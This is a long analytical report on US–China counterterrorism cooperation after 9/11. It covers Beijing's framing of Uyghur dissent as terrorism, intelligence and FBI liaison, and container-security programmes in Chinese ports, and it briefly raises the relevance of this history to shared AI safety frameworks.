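# US–China counterterrorism cooperation after 9/11, Beijing's use of it against Uyghur separatism, and what it implies for shared AI safety frameworks

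## Xinjiang before 2001 and what each government wanted after 9/11

The United States and China spent much of 2001 quarrelling, but after al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September they began to cooperate against terrorism. They exchanged intelligence, screened containers in Chinese ports and, in 2002, both backed the UN listing of a little-known Uyghur militant group as terrorist. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of north-west China, and the Chinese government had been suppressing separatism among them for decades. After the attacks, it presented this campaign, which also suppressed a good deal of peaceful dissent, as part of the shared fight against terrorism. The episode is relevant again because the two governments are negotiating over AI safety, and a government might also use a shared framework for domestic purposes.

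### Xinjiang under Chinese rule

Xinjiang makes up about a sixth of China's land area and borders eight countries, including Afghanistan and Pakistan. In 2001 it had some 18 million people. About eight million were Uyghurs and 7.5 million were Han, China's majority ethnic group, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2001), a briefing on the region from the month after the attacks.

The Qing empire conquered the region in the mid-eighteenth century and made it a province in 1884 under the name Xinjiang, "new frontier". *Violent separatism in Xinjiang* (Millward 2004) notes several attempts to break away all or part of the region before 1949. Many Uyghurs prefer the name East Turkestan, which two short-lived republics used, one in the early 1930s and the other, with Soviet backing, from 1944 to 1949. Communist troops ended the second republic, and in 1955 Beijing organised the territory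 as the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region.

*U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan 2010), a survey for the US Congress, reports that Uyghurs complain of forced assimilation instead of autonomy. They resent controls on religion, the heavy military presence, forced birth control and, perhaps most of all, Han immigration. Han made up 6 per cent of Xinjiang's population in 1949 and about 40 per cent by 2000. *China's Relations with Central Asian States and Problems with Terrorism* (McNeal and Dumbaugh 2002) describes how Beijing began the settlement with retired soldiers, organised into the Production and Construction Corps. Migration continued through the 1990s on a larger scale than officials had admitted. The 2000 census showed that the Han population had grown by 31.6 per cent in ten years, twice the rate of the local minorities.

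When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Kazakhs, Kyrgyz, Uzbeks and Tajiks across the border gained their own states, and some Uyghurs hoped to do the same. Others would settle for cultural distinctness and autonomy inside China, and some are content with integration, according to *The East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM)*, a Council on Foreign Relations background paper on the group that Washington listed as a terrorist organization in 2002.

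### The unrest of the 1990s

*Uyghur Muslim Ethnic Separatism in Xinjiang, China* (Davis, 2008) dates the start of a more violent decade to an armed uprising at Baren in April 1990. In March 1996 the Politburo Standing Committee set out its policy on Xinjiang in a secret directive, Document No. 7, which covered ten issues, from tighter control of religion to the readiness of the army and police. A month later Beijing launched "Strike Hard", a national campaign against crime that also targeted separatists in Xinjiang and Tibet.

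Campaigns of this kind depend on speed. Superiors press local officials to take up cases, and courts apply a party formula known as "the two basics", under which arrest, prosecution and judgment should follow promptly once the basic truth is clear and the basic evidence is verified. Courts sentence defendants in groups, often at public rallies. The charges can be vague. When the authorities arrested twenty-five people in Kashgar in April 2001 for allegedly plotting to create an East Turkestan republic, Human Rights Watch found no specific act in the charges.

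On 5 February 1997 Uyghurs demonstrated in Gulja, a town near the Kazakh border that the Chinese call Yining. Accounts of the cause conflict, but Kan describes a protest against executions and the security crackdown. The demonstration began peacefully. Amnesty International's *No justice for the victims of the 1997 crackdown in Gulja (Yining)* (2003) reports that days of sporadic rioting followed, leaving civilians and members of the security forces dead or injured. The security forces then went systematically through the streets, detaining thousands of people, including relatives of suspected protesters. Nobody outside the government knows how many people died. Human Rights Watch cites a conservative estimate of nine, while Kan writes "perhaps hundreds". That April a court sentenced thirty people before a crowd of more than 5,000. Reuters reported that about a hundred people rushed forward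 to free the prisoners and that police opened fire, killing two.

The attack that Beijing could most easily cite in its later case happened between the protest and that trial. According to Kan, three bombs exploded on three buses in Urumqi, the regional capital, on 25 February, and two more failed to go off. Human Rights Watch puts the attack in March and counts two buses. Many reports connected the date with the mourning for Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, who had died six days earlier, but Kan thinks the crackdown in Gulja was the more likely trigger. More bombings followed that spring, including some in Beijing and near Guangzhou. The Chinese authorities did not label the ones outside Xinjiang as terrorism.

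The violence became less frequent and less severe after the late 1990s, perhaps because of Chinese policing, according to the East-West Center, which published Millward's study. In April 1998 a report on crime in an official Chinese journal stated that the country had no terrorist organisations. On 2 September 2001 the chairman of Xinjiang's government told a Hong Kong newspaper that the region was by no means "a place where violence and terrorist accidents take place very often". Officials had pipeline investors to reassure at the time, so his statement is also weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claims his government began making within weeks.

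Repression continued after the violence subsided. Amnesty International's *Gross human rights violations in the Xinjiang Uighur Autonomous Region must stop* (1999) described summary executions, torture and unfair political trials that the outside world had barely noticed. A new Strike Hard campaign began in April 2001, and by 10 May the Xinjiang authorities were prosecuting 3,701 cases. A senior judge said more than 300,000 people had attended the sentencing rallies.

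### Dissent, separatism, armed resistance and terrorism

Chinese officials used one vocabulary for four different things.

Peaceful dissent includes prayer, teaching, publishing and association that the state has not authorised. Osman Yimit, a trader from Kucha, set up an unregistered aid fund for poor families. He was arrested in April 2001 and sentenced to seven years in prison for endangering the social order and "engaging in separatist activities".

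Separatism is an aim that people can pursue by any method or merely hold as an opinion. The East Turkestan National Congress, a federation of exile associations in Munich, consistently advocated peaceful means to "real autonomy" or independence.

Armed resistance means using force against the state's armed personnel. A Hong Kong newspaper reported, for example, that an armed group attacked two prisons near Gulja in August 1998, killing nine guards and freeing eighty prisoners.

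The attack on the Urumqi buses was terrorism against civilians. In October 2001, Human Rights Watch called it the only known time separatists had attacked civilians indiscriminately.

The distinction between armed resistance and terrorism is the hardest to maintain. Uyghur and human rights groups insist on it, but the assassination of a local politician is hard to classify as either. American law does not draw the distinction sharply either. Executive Order 13224, which Washington uses to freeze terrorists' assets, covers violent acts that appear intended "to influence the policy of a government by intimidation or coercion", which could include an attack on a police station as well as a bomb on a bus. Even so, Yimit's aid fund is clearly not terrorism.

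Beijing made little effort to distinguish between them. By 9/11, it and its Central Asian neighbours were already speaking of the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and religious extremism. Amnesty International's *China*, which urges Beijing not to use counterterrorism as cover for repression, says most of what the authorities call separatism is peaceful opposition or dissent.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that there was a real security problem. Some Uyghurs had fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan. Those captured by the Taliban's Afghan enemies told *Le Monde* that they had come as individuals, after studying at religious schools in Pakistan. But Human Rights Watch found no evidence that foreign Islamist networks supported Uyghur separatist organisations in general.

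### The first exchanges

American relations with China were poor in the summer of 2001. When George W. Bush took office that January, the Director of Central Intelligence told him that the three top concerns for American security were terrorism, weapons proliferation and China. On 1 April a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew for 11 days. Beijing refused to let the Americans fly the plane out and insisted that they cut it up and ship it home in a Russian cargo plane. It also billed them $1 million, and the Pentagon offered $34,567. In April Washington also approved arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, and in September it put sanctions on a Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan.

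Jiang Zemin, China's president, sent Bush a message of condolence within hours of the attacks and promised cooperation when they spoke by telephone on 12 September. That day China voted with the rest of the Security Council for Resolution 1368, and on 28 September it did the same for Resolution 1373. Both resolutions called for combating terrorism. Washington needed China's votes because China holds a veto in the Council.

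Beijing also had views on how the Americans should fight. On 18 September Jiang told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that a war on terrorism required conclusive evidence, specific targets so as to spare the innocent, compliance with the UN Charter and a role for the Security Council. Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister, brought much the same list to Washington that week. The Pacific Forum, which published a quarterly survey of US–China relations, read these as principles rather than preconditions for Chinese consent, and events bear this out. On 20 September Beijing spoke of "unconditional support". The Jamestown Foundation's *Sino-American Relations* records that by the time the bombing of Afghanistan began in October, Beijing no longer insisted that military action take place under direct UN auspices.

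China's other request lasted longer. On 18 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Zhu Bangzao, said that since the United States had asked for help against terrorism, China had reason to ask for "support and understanding in the fight against terrorism and separatists", according to a Reuters report in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 18 September, 2001* (2001). Asked whether China was setting conditions for its support, such as an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, Zhu replied, "We are not making bargains here." In October another spokesman, Sun Yuxi, called the struggle against East Turkestan militants "part and parcel" of the international fight against terrorism, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

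### What each side was after

Besides the votes, Washington wanted help with Pakistan, China's long-standing partner and the Taliban's neighbour. How much China helped there is unclear. A Chinese envoy met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, on 18 September, five days after Musharraf had agreed to side with the Americans. Washington also wanted intelligence. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, said China "has knowledge and information" that might be useful, and a senior official called intelligence and information in some ways the most useful thing China could offer, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by A Senior Administration Official on President Bush's Meetings* (2001).

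The same official praised China for sealing its border with Afghanistan. This took China little effort, because the border is short and mountainous and, as a London newspaper reported in September 2001, was already permanently closed to official traffic. Washington perhaps benefited more from calm relations with China, since it did not need another crisis like Hainan while a war was beginning in Central Asia. On the night of September 11, Bush had told his National Security Council that the attacks offered a "great opportunity" to engage Russia and China.

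Beijing wanted above all a stable relationship with the United States. It had been looking for a new basis for one since the Soviet Union, their common enemy, disappeared. Bush's campaign had spoken of "strategic competition", but at their first meeting, in Shanghai on 19 October, he and Jiang committed to a "constructive and cooperative" relationship. Glaser judged in *Face to Face in Shanghai*, a survey of the last quarter of 2001, that Beijing saw the new phrase as the meeting's most important achievement. Jia (2002), a Chinese scholar writing nine months after the attacks, also found in *Impact of 9.11 on Sino-U.S. Relations* that relations had improved significantly.

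Beijing also wanted limits on American power in Central Asia. It welcomed an attack on the Taliban, whom it suspected of training Uyghurs, but it did not want American bases on its western border once the Taliban had gone. Bush assured Jiang that he did not intend to keep a military presence in the region.

Beijing also wanted recognition that China had a terrorism problem of its own, which in practice meant less American criticism of its conduct in Xinjiang. Sources disagree on whether this was a condition of Chinese help. The Jamestown Foundation's *Widening the Definition of Terrorism* presents it as one, saying that if Washington wanted that help, it should stop complaining about Beijing's tough tactics. Tang, however, asked for no quid pro quo in Washington, and Glaser writes that Beijing sought none but hoped, perhaps even expected, that there would eventually be "some payback". The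 public record fits an expectation better than a deal. That may have suited Beijing, since terrorism was far more urgent for the Americans and they had the stronger reason to keep their partner content.

Standing beside Jiang in Shanghai, Bush said that "the war on terrorism must never be an excuse to persecute minorities" (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Shanghai*, 2001). One of his officials told reporters that the two men had discussed how important it was not to equate every separatist movement with terrorism. Bush also told business leaders at the same summit that ethnic minorities "must know that their rights will be safeguarded" (WWRN, *Bush warns leaders against persecution of minorities*, a reposted news story). In his public reply, Jiang said that China opposed terrorism in all its forms and asked for clearly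 defined targets, but he did not mention minorities.

Bush announced no consequence for ignoring the warning, and the cooperation went ahead separately. Much of it was unlikely to hurt a trader in Kucha. A Security Council vote about Afghanistan gave the police in Xinjiang no new power over him, but a file of suspects that both countries' intelligence services had worked on could, as could US endorsement of a "terrorist" label. The risk that a partner would use the cooperation for its own ends therefore depended on the kind of cooperation.

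## Intelligence sharing, police liaison and security equipment

On 25 September 2001, Chinese counterterrorism experts came to Washington for a first round of talks. The State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the delegations, which also included police and intelligence officials, according to the Pacific Forum. Powell had indicated a few days earlier that the two governments were discussing intelligence but not military cooperation. Kan quotes a description of the meeting as "productive" but does not report what the experts told each other.

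Over the following year the two governments added twice-yearly consultations, a working group on terrorist finance and an FBI office in Beijing. Washington also let some security equipment into China, despite the sanctions it imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Neither government has published much of what passed through these channels, so the best evidence of their value is what the officials who used them said and which results they chose to name.

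### The consultations

Francis Taylor, the State Department's coordinator for counterterrorism, led the American side at the second round, in Beijing in early December 2001. This time the Pentagon and the Treasury also sent officials. Taylor's counterpart was Li Baodong, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for international organisations, who had represented China at human rights talks in Washington two months earlier. Taylor also met two vice foreign ministers and a deputy chief of the Chinese general staff.

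The two sides agreed to consult twice a year, which Taylor said did not rule out "frequent, in fact even daily, contacts" among experts. He counted coordination at the UN, shared intelligence, police liaison and the monitoring of financial networks as Chinese cooperation. He said China had also responded "quickly and positively" to specific American requests. In *US China Terrorism*, a VOA radio report, Randle (2001) quotes him calling the partnership "robust" and "evolving".

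Taylor still had a request pending during his visit, so he was unlikely to complain in public. Even so, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2001) concluded from his account that many issues still divided the two sides. One was Xinjiang. VOA reported that Taylor told reporters the "legitimate social and economic challenges" there called for political answers and "not necessarily" for counterterrorism. He also said Washington had not decided whether to send home some Chinese nationals, apparently from Xinjiang, who had been captured while fighting for the Taliban.

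The first harsh criticism of the intelligence China shared came in April 2002, when Tommy Franks, who commanded the war in Afghanistan, and Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, each said it was not specific enough, particularly compared with what the Philippines, Singapore and Malaysia provided. Eight months later James Kelly, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, was much more positive. In a speech at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, he said the two governments were sharing information on terrorism "to an unprecedented extent, but making judgments independently".

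Both assessments can be true, because the exchange could be unprecedented for the two countries and still fall short of what the commanders needed. Kelly's speech also partly supports the commanders' assessment. He credited Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines with stopping planned attacks, but for China he named no plot or arrest. The only result he mentioned was Washington's decision that summer to list ETIM, a Uyghur group, as terrorist. He denied that the listing was a concession to Beijing and said it rested on independent evidence.

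Washington was sensible to judge Chinese claims independently, because Beijing had an interest in making Uyghur groups look dangerous. But independent judgement did not limit what Chinese police did with American information, and outsiders could not tell how independent the judgements were while the evidence stayed secret. Washington also reportedly gave Beijing access to some of its own sources in September 2002, when it let Chinese interrogators question Uyghur detainees at Guantánamo.

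The exchange went on after the Bush administration. In July 2009 Barack Obama called for "continued" intelligence sharing and urged Beijing to respect its ethnic and religious minorities. A few weeks later Yang Hui, the head of Chinese military intelligence, reportedly visited his American counterpart in Washington, where he complained about leaks to the press and raised Uyghurs' alleged terrorist ties. Beijing was therefore still using the channel to argue its case about Xinjiang eight years after the first meeting.

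### Terrorist finance

The finance experts first met at the Treasury from 29 to 31 May 2002. They visited the FBI's Financial Review Group and two Treasury operations, Green Quest and the financial-crime unit FinCEN, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The United States and China Meet to Discuss Terrorist Financing Concerns*. The two governments planned to meet twice a year and take turns hosting.

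Every UN member state must freeze the assets of those on the Security Council's 1267 list, but the US list under Executive Order 13224 does not bind Chinese banks. *Patterns of Global Terrorism 2002* (2003), an annual survey by the U.S. Department of State, reports that Beijing treated names on the two lists alike and prompted Chinese financial institutions to find and freeze the assets of designated terrorists. A US designation could therefore lead to an account being frozen in China even if the Security Council had not listed its holder.

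The department credited China with "some progress" in financial monitoring but gave no figure for the money frozen. It also wrote that Beijing shared information through police channels about people "possibly involved in terrorist activities". It did not say who they were or how often the information was accurate.

The arrangement gave Beijing little new power at home, where it could already freeze any account it chose. But it could not reach the money of Uyghurs abroad unless their names were on the American or UN list.

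### The FBI office

Washington had wanted an FBI office in its Beijing embassy for years. Thomas Fuentes, then chief of the FBI's organised crime section, said in March 2002 that the bureau had been "very close" to opening one before politics interfered, CBS News reported. Obstacles included an American investigation into whether Chinese interests had illegally funded US election campaigns, and the Hainan crisis. China gave permission when Bush visited Beijing in February 2002.

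Fuentes expected the Beijing office to have only one or two agents, when the FBI had about 150 in 44 offices overseas. He listed organised crime, human trafficking and fraud ahead of counterterrorism among the office's tasks. The attaché arrived in September. *U.S. and P.R.C. Strengthen Enforcement Cooperation and FBI Opens Beijing Office* (Zagaris, 2002) reports that John Ashcroft, the attorney general, announced the opening on 24 October. Jiang arrived at Bush's ranch in Texas the next day.

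In public, officials mostly cited results against ordinary crime. In April 2004 Robert Mueller became the first FBI director to visit Beijing, and he made the bureau's office there permanent. Afterwards he told reporters in Hong Kong that the office's most significant case, "certainly from the perspective of Beijing", was a bank fraud (USINFO, *FBI Director Looks Forward to Building Strong Ties with Beijing*, 2004). American agents had just handed over Yu Zhendong, whom the Chinese authorities accused of embezzling as much as $500 million (China Daily, 2004). Mueller said China had also returned some fugitives to the United States and had prosecuted its own citizens at home for crimes they had committed in America.

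When a reporter then asked about progress against terrorism, Mueller credited Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia with helping to devastate al-Qaeda's leadership. He also praised the exchange of intelligence with Hong Kong, the Philippines, Thailand and Australia, but did not name mainland China.

In June 2007 Fuentes, by then head of the FBI's international operations, came to Beijing for a meeting of a joint liaison group. Schearf, in *US Federal Bureau of Investigation Seeks Further Cooperation with China*, reported that Fuentes was satisfied with Chinese help over fugitives, given that the two countries had no extradition treaty. He wanted more information from the Chinese on terrorism, the bureau's top priority. He also said the FBI was still assessing whether Beijing's claims of an international terrorist threat in Xinjiang were valid.

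By then nearly five years had passed since Washington listed ETIM. The two positions are compatible, since a small group can have links to al-Qaeda without posing much of a threat in Xinjiang. But if Chinese police had strong evidence of such a threat, they had either not shared it with the FBI or not convinced the bureau. The State Department reported no acts of international terrorism in China in any year from 2002 to 2007.

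Beijing also wanted access to American data. U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Chinese Counterterrorism Officials Still Interested in NCTC Visit* (2008), a leaked secret cable, reports that Wu Shifan, a Foreign Ministry official, asked in June 2008 for access to FBI databases and the passenger lists of flights to China. The Americans had explained in March that they ran an exchange with other countries, which supplied the names of potential terrorists and received passenger lists and related police information in return. They would not extend the exchange to China. When Wu asked again, the embassy repeated that Chinese officials would get no access to FBI databases, but offered to explore other areas of cooperation.

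The refusal mattered less for passenger lists than for databases, because US airlines already had to give the Chinese government passenger data to fly there. The United States can consider who is asking about a suspect, and why, before it answers, but a foreign police force that can search a database itself can look up an exiled critic as easily as a bomber. The lack of an extradition treaty gave Washington similar discretion, since it could send an accused embezzler back to China without taking on a general duty to return the people Beijing wanted.

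### Security equipment

After the Tiananmen crackdown, Congress barred exports to China of arms, satellites and "crime control equipment", though it let the president waive the ban. Bush did so twice in January 2002, both times for equipment with no obvious use against dissidents. The first waiver, on 9 January, allowed the export of a bomb containment and disposal unit to the Shanghai fire department. The second let officials consider licences for equipment to clean up chemical weapons that Japan had left in China in the Second World War.

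Beijing was selective about accepting American help with security for the August 2008 Olympics. When the FBI offered its expertise in June 2007, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China was "keen to cooperate with other countries" on security, according to China Daily's *China ready to work with other countries on Olympic security* (2007). But China turned down help from the Pentagon, which had helped with an exercise, satellite imagery and barriers for the 2004 Athens games. American officials and corporate sponsors also struggled to learn China's security plans. Still, Ho's *FBI Chief Impressed With Beijing Olympics Security* reported that Mueller said he was "very much impressed" by the preparations when he visited in January 2008.

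Washington reportedly approved exports of sensitive equipment and expertise to both the Chinese security services and the army, including devices for detecting explosives and radiation. The State Department said the exports needed no presidential waiver. The Energy Department also sent a Nuclear Emergency Support Team to help search for any radiological bomb (a device that spreads radioactive material).

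Sander Levin chaired the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights there. At a hearing in February 2008, he warned that surveillance equipment would remain "in the hands of China's public security" and state security organs after the Beijing Olympics, and that they might use it to monitor political activists, religious believers and ethnic minorities.

Levin was describing a risk rather than a known case, but he had good grounds for concern. In March 2007 the minister of public security had called for "striking hard" at "hostile forces" to keep the games stable. These included separatists, religious extremists and "evil cults" such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. That year the government also reportedly stepped up intelligence gathering on foreigners it suspected of planning protests, including people in non-governmental organisations.

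How much this matters depends on the device. A radiation detector is of little use for finding a dissident, but a camera network that can follow a suspected bomber through a crowd can also follow a protester, and it will still work after the Games. On 30 June 2008 Bush temporarily waived the arms sanctions so that competitors could bring sporting guns into China and American film crews could bring cameras with military gyroscopes, on the understanding that everything would return to the United States. Kan mentions no such condition for the equipment that went to the Chinese security forces.

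### Limited but stabilising

Kan concluded overall that the cooperation was limited but its "tone and context" helped to stabilise relations without transforming them. She kept that wording in her 15 July 2010 edition.

The evidence for stability is mostly diplomatic. Powell told Congress in February 2002 that China had "helped in the war against terrorism", and Bush went to Beijing that month, his second trip to China in four months. In October he received Jiang in Texas and called the two countries "allies in the fight against global terror", according to the Pacific Forum. The two countries resumed formal defence talks that December, the first under Bush. China's defence white paper that month still criticised American policy, but unlike the 2000 edition it did not name the United States.

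It is harder to show that counterterrorism caused the improvement, because both governments wanted calmer relations anyway and the shared campaign gave them an opportunity to pursue them. The improvement was also limited. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, testified in February 2002 that the attacks had not altered "the fundamentals" of China's approach to the United States, and the white papers of 2004 and 2006 again criticised Washington by name.

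Other evidence shows more directly that the cooperation was limited. China sent no troops to Afghanistan and offered neither airfields nor airspace, although Washington had not asked for them. The Pentagon's June 2002 list of foreign contributions to the war counted 50 countries in the coalition and left China out. China did contribute relief supplies and money, and in January 2002 Jiang promised Afghanistan $150 million for reconstruction over four to five years.

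The two countries' aims in Central Asia also diverged. In July 2005 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that China and Russia had formed with four Central Asian states, called for a deadline for foreign coalition forces to leave their bases in the region. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff accused Beijing and Moscow of "trying to bully" their smaller neighbours. That September, in a speech urging China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the world, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick said that after "a good start" China and the United States "can do more together" against terrorism, which in diplomatic language was a mild complaint.

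Chinese-made weapons drew sharper American complaints. Anti-aircraft missiles, rocket-propelled grenades and ammunition from China had turned up in Afghan caches in 2001 and 2002, but the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, played down the finds because Afghanistan was full of old weapons from all over the world. In June 2007 the Taliban used Chinese-made HN-5 missiles. The Bush administration believed that arms were reaching the Taliban through Iran and directed most of its anger at Iran, but it also protested to Beijing about Chinese sales to Iran. A Pentagon official said that "partners do not provide weapons to people who support those who kill our troops".

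This shows that Beijing would not give up a profitable arms trade for the common campaign. The Foreign Ministry called China's sales "normal", and China and Russia kept a ban on Iran's arms imports out of the Security Council's 2007 sanctions. None of this shows that Beijing armed the Taliban, because some of the weapons may have dated from the 1980s, when China supplied Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and Iran made a similar missile of its own.

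### The later decline

The U.S. State Department's assessments became blunter. Its *Country Reports on Terrorism 2011* (2012) said cooperation "was marginal". *Country Reports on Terrorism 2012* (2013) said it "remained marginal with little reciprocity in information exchanges", and *Country Reports on Terrorism 2013* (2014) repeated that judgement almost word for word. In this period the department also wrote that Beijing did not always distinguish political dissent from advocacy of violence and had used counterterrorism as a pretext.

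Steinbock (2014) reports in *Destabilizing Terror and US-Chinese Counterterrorism*, a commentary published by a Shanghai research institute, that Beijing quickly rejected the "marginal" verdict. He connects the reaction with two recent attacks. In March 2014, attackers killed almost 30 people and wounded 140 at a railway station in Kunming, in south-west China. A later explosion at the station in Urumqi killed three people, including the two attackers. China could now point to much graver violence against civilians than in 2001, but Washington was giving it less credit as a partner.

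"Little reciprocity" was an American judgement, and Chinese officials who had asked for FBI data without getting it might have said the same of the Americans. China also had other partners by then. In 2013 it held joint counterterrorism exercises with countries including Russia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, all three of which belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and already used Beijing's term "three evils".

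## Container inspection in Chinese ports

Container inspection left a clearer record than intelligence sharing because US Customs counted the containers and auditors checked its figures. US Customs launched the Container Security Initiative (CSI) in January 2002, fearing that terrorists might hide a nuclear or radiological weapon in one of the millions of containers that enter American ports each year. Under CSI, small teams of American officers stationed at foreign ports pick out suspicious containers bound for the United States and ask the local customs service to inspect them before loading.

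US Customs considered a terrorist attack using a shipping container unlikely but potentially disastrous, according to *Container Security* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In a 2002 simulation by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, participants responded to "dirty bombs" in containers by closing every American seaport for 12 days. The firm estimated that this would cost the US economy $58 billion. Such a closure would also have hurt Chinese exporters.

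### From Crawford to Shenzhen

Bush and Jiang met at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, on 25 October 2002 and agreed in principle that China would join the Container Security Initiative (CSI), along with other steps on terrorism. On 29 July 2003, Robert Bonner, the head of American customs, and his Chinese counterpart, Mu Xinsheng, signed a declaration of principles in Beijing covering Shanghai and Shenzhen, as MarineLink's *China Joins CSI* (2003) reported. American customs uses non-binding documents for these arrangements, so it cannot compel a host country to inspect anything.

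Shanghai opened 21 months later. The two customs chiefs announced the start on 27 April 2005, according to a press release reprinted in *Shanghai Joins Container Security Initiative* (2005), and an official American list dates the port's operations from 28 April. Shenzhen followed on 24 June, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Container Security Initiative Port of Shenzhen, China, is Operational* (2005). None of these announcements explains the delay, but a host had to have scanning machines and radiation detectors, and to commit to using an automated risk-assessment system and sharing data with the Americans.

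Politics affected the order in which ports joined. Washington wanted the 20 ports that shipped the most containers to the United States, including Shanghai and Shenzhen. The last to join was Kaohsiung, in Taiwan, a month after Shenzhen. Kan notes that the Bush administration discussed an agreement with Taiwan only after Beijing had signed its own. Kan does not say that Beijing asked for this order, but Washington seems to have been careful about Chinese sensitivities even on cargo inspection.

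China's most obvious interest was trade. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Container Security Initiative (CSI) Fact Sheet* (2005) said that containers examined abroad would clear American customs faster. It also said that after a terrorist attack using a container, CSI ports would suffer the least disruption and have "a competitive advantage". Hong Kong, Singapore and Yokohama were operating under the programme by May 2003, so Shanghai and Shenzhen risked being at a disadvantage to their neighbours while they remained outside it. The fact sheet was promotional, however, and gave no figures for the time exporters saved.

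Membership was reciprocal, so a partner could send customs officers to major American ports to check cargo bound for its territory, and American customs would share information in return. The state newspaper China Daily explained this clause in its report on the Shanghai launch, *Terror threat spawns co-operation*. By October 2005 only Japan and Canada had stationed officers in American ports. The clause may still have been useful to Beijing, because it made the stationing of American officers in Shanghai look like an exchange between equals.

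### One container from Shanghai to Los Angeles

At least 24 hours before loading a US-bound container at a Chinese port, the shipping line must send American customs 14 items of information about the cargo. A computer program called the Automated Targeting System applies rules to this information and to what the importer has declared, and gives the shipment a risk score.

The American officers in Shanghai consider the score, the bill of lading (the carrier's document describing the cargo and the voyage), and anything Chinese customs has told them. If they judge the risk low, the container goes aboard without inspection. Otherwise they investigate further, and if they conclude the risk is high, they ask Chinese customs to inspect the container.

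Chinese officers then read the bill of lading and the Americans' reasons for the request, and decide whether to inspect the container. The Americans carry no weapons, cannot arrest anyone and have no legal authority to inspect a container in a foreign port. If the Chinese officers agree, they put the container through an X-ray or gamma-ray machine and check it for radiation. The image shows differences in density, so a solid block among hollow chairs would stand out. Under the programme's normal procedure, American officers watch the scan and can study the image, and the two sides decide together whether to open the container. If they found a weapon, the Chinese authorities would be responsible for disposing of it and for any prosecution.

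If Chinese customs declines to inspect a container, the ship can still sail with it, but the Americans place a hold on it so that their colleagues inspect it in Los Angeles. If the American team believes a container is an immediate danger and cannot persuade the host to inspect it, the team can ask the National Targeting Center in the United States for a "do-not-load" order. This order bars the shipping line from unloading the container in the United States until someone has dealt with the danger. It needs no Chinese consent because the United States controls its own ports. GAO reported in April 2005 that American customs had issued six such orders worldwide.

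### What the auditors measured

The first full figures cover the whole programme up to September 2004, before Shanghai opened. American teams had reviewed only 65 per cent of the US-bound shipments going through CSI ports, mainly because they had too few people. Some hosts limited the size of the teams or had no office space for them, and the State Department put the average cost of each overseas post at about $430,000. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the computer had rated the other 35 per cent as low-risk. But two of the four teams GAO visited reviewed shipments in order of departure rather than by risk score, so they could have missed dangerous ones.

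Hosts inspected 72 per cent of the containers the Americans referred to them. They refused only 1 per cent, generally because they thought the Americans were looking for something other than a security threat, such as drugs. The rest went uninspected overseas for other reasons. Between July and September 2004, American ports inspected about 93 per cent of the shipments the teams referred for inspection on arrival.

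The numbers improved considerably. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) reports that in the 2007 fiscal year hosts examined almost 137,000 containers, about 96 per cent of those referred. Around 5,200 requests failed for practical reasons, such as the container already being on the ship. Hosts refused fewer than 400, less than 0.3 per cent of all requests. By September 2007 US customs said it was reviewing every US-bound shipment from CSI ports, with officers in the United States helping the teams at the busiest ones. Recruitment was still difficult, with only nine qualified applicants for 40 permanent posts abroad.

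These figures measure how often hosts inspected containers, but not how well. In 2006 Congress told the department to set minimum standards for the scanners in CSI ports, but customs had still not done so by November 2007. Officials said customs was not a standard-setting organisation and that foreign scanners raised questions of sovereignty. Yet customs had set standards for its own ports in 2005, and it recommended machines from only five of the seven manufacturers it tested. Without minimum standards for CSI ports, a Chinese inspection could count as a success even if the scanner was too weak to penetrate steel shielding.

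No one can say how many attacks the programme prevented. By 2005, inspectors had found automatic weapons and ammunition but no weapons of mass destruction. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2013) reported that there was still no known case of anyone using a container to transport such a weapon.

Most of these numbers are not specific to China. Kan interviewed the American teams in Shanghai and Hong Kong around August 2005, and reports that Hong Kong's customs authorities were "more cooperative and efficient" than Shanghai's. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs service. It had also been running the programme for about two years, and Shanghai for only a few months, so Shanghai's inexperience may explain some of the difference.

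In July 2013 CSI covered 58 ports in 32 countries, which together shipped more than 80 per cent of America's imported containers. GAO's auditors visited six countries that year, not including China. They found that US customs had not reassessed the risks of its CSI ports since 2005. Officials were reluctant to withdraw from a port partly because doing so might damage relations with the host country, so a port's continued membership is weak evidence that its inspections are useful. Customs later produced a matrix of port risks, according to a GAO follow-up. These findings do not establish whether American officers are still working in Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2026, or how many requests Chinese customs now accepts.

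### Radiation detectors at Yangshan

A second, narrower American programme, the Megaports Initiative, installs equipment in foreign ports to detect nuclear and other radioactive material. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration runs it. China and the United States signed a memorandum in November 2005. They then negotiated its 11 annexes from February 2006 to May 2007, according to Xinhua's *China, US start Megaports Initiative pilot project* (2011). The pilot project at Yangshan, Shanghai's deep-water port, did not start until 7 December 2011.

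Shanghai's port received 18 sets of detectors and a control centre, according to The Maritime Executive's *China and U.S. Launch Radiation Detection System at Shanghai Port* (2011). The Americans later handed the system over to Chinese customs, which promised to operate and maintain it long term, according to an undated notice by CBRNE Central, a news site on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Megaports was meant to work the same way elsewhere, with the American agency transferring the equipment to its partners.

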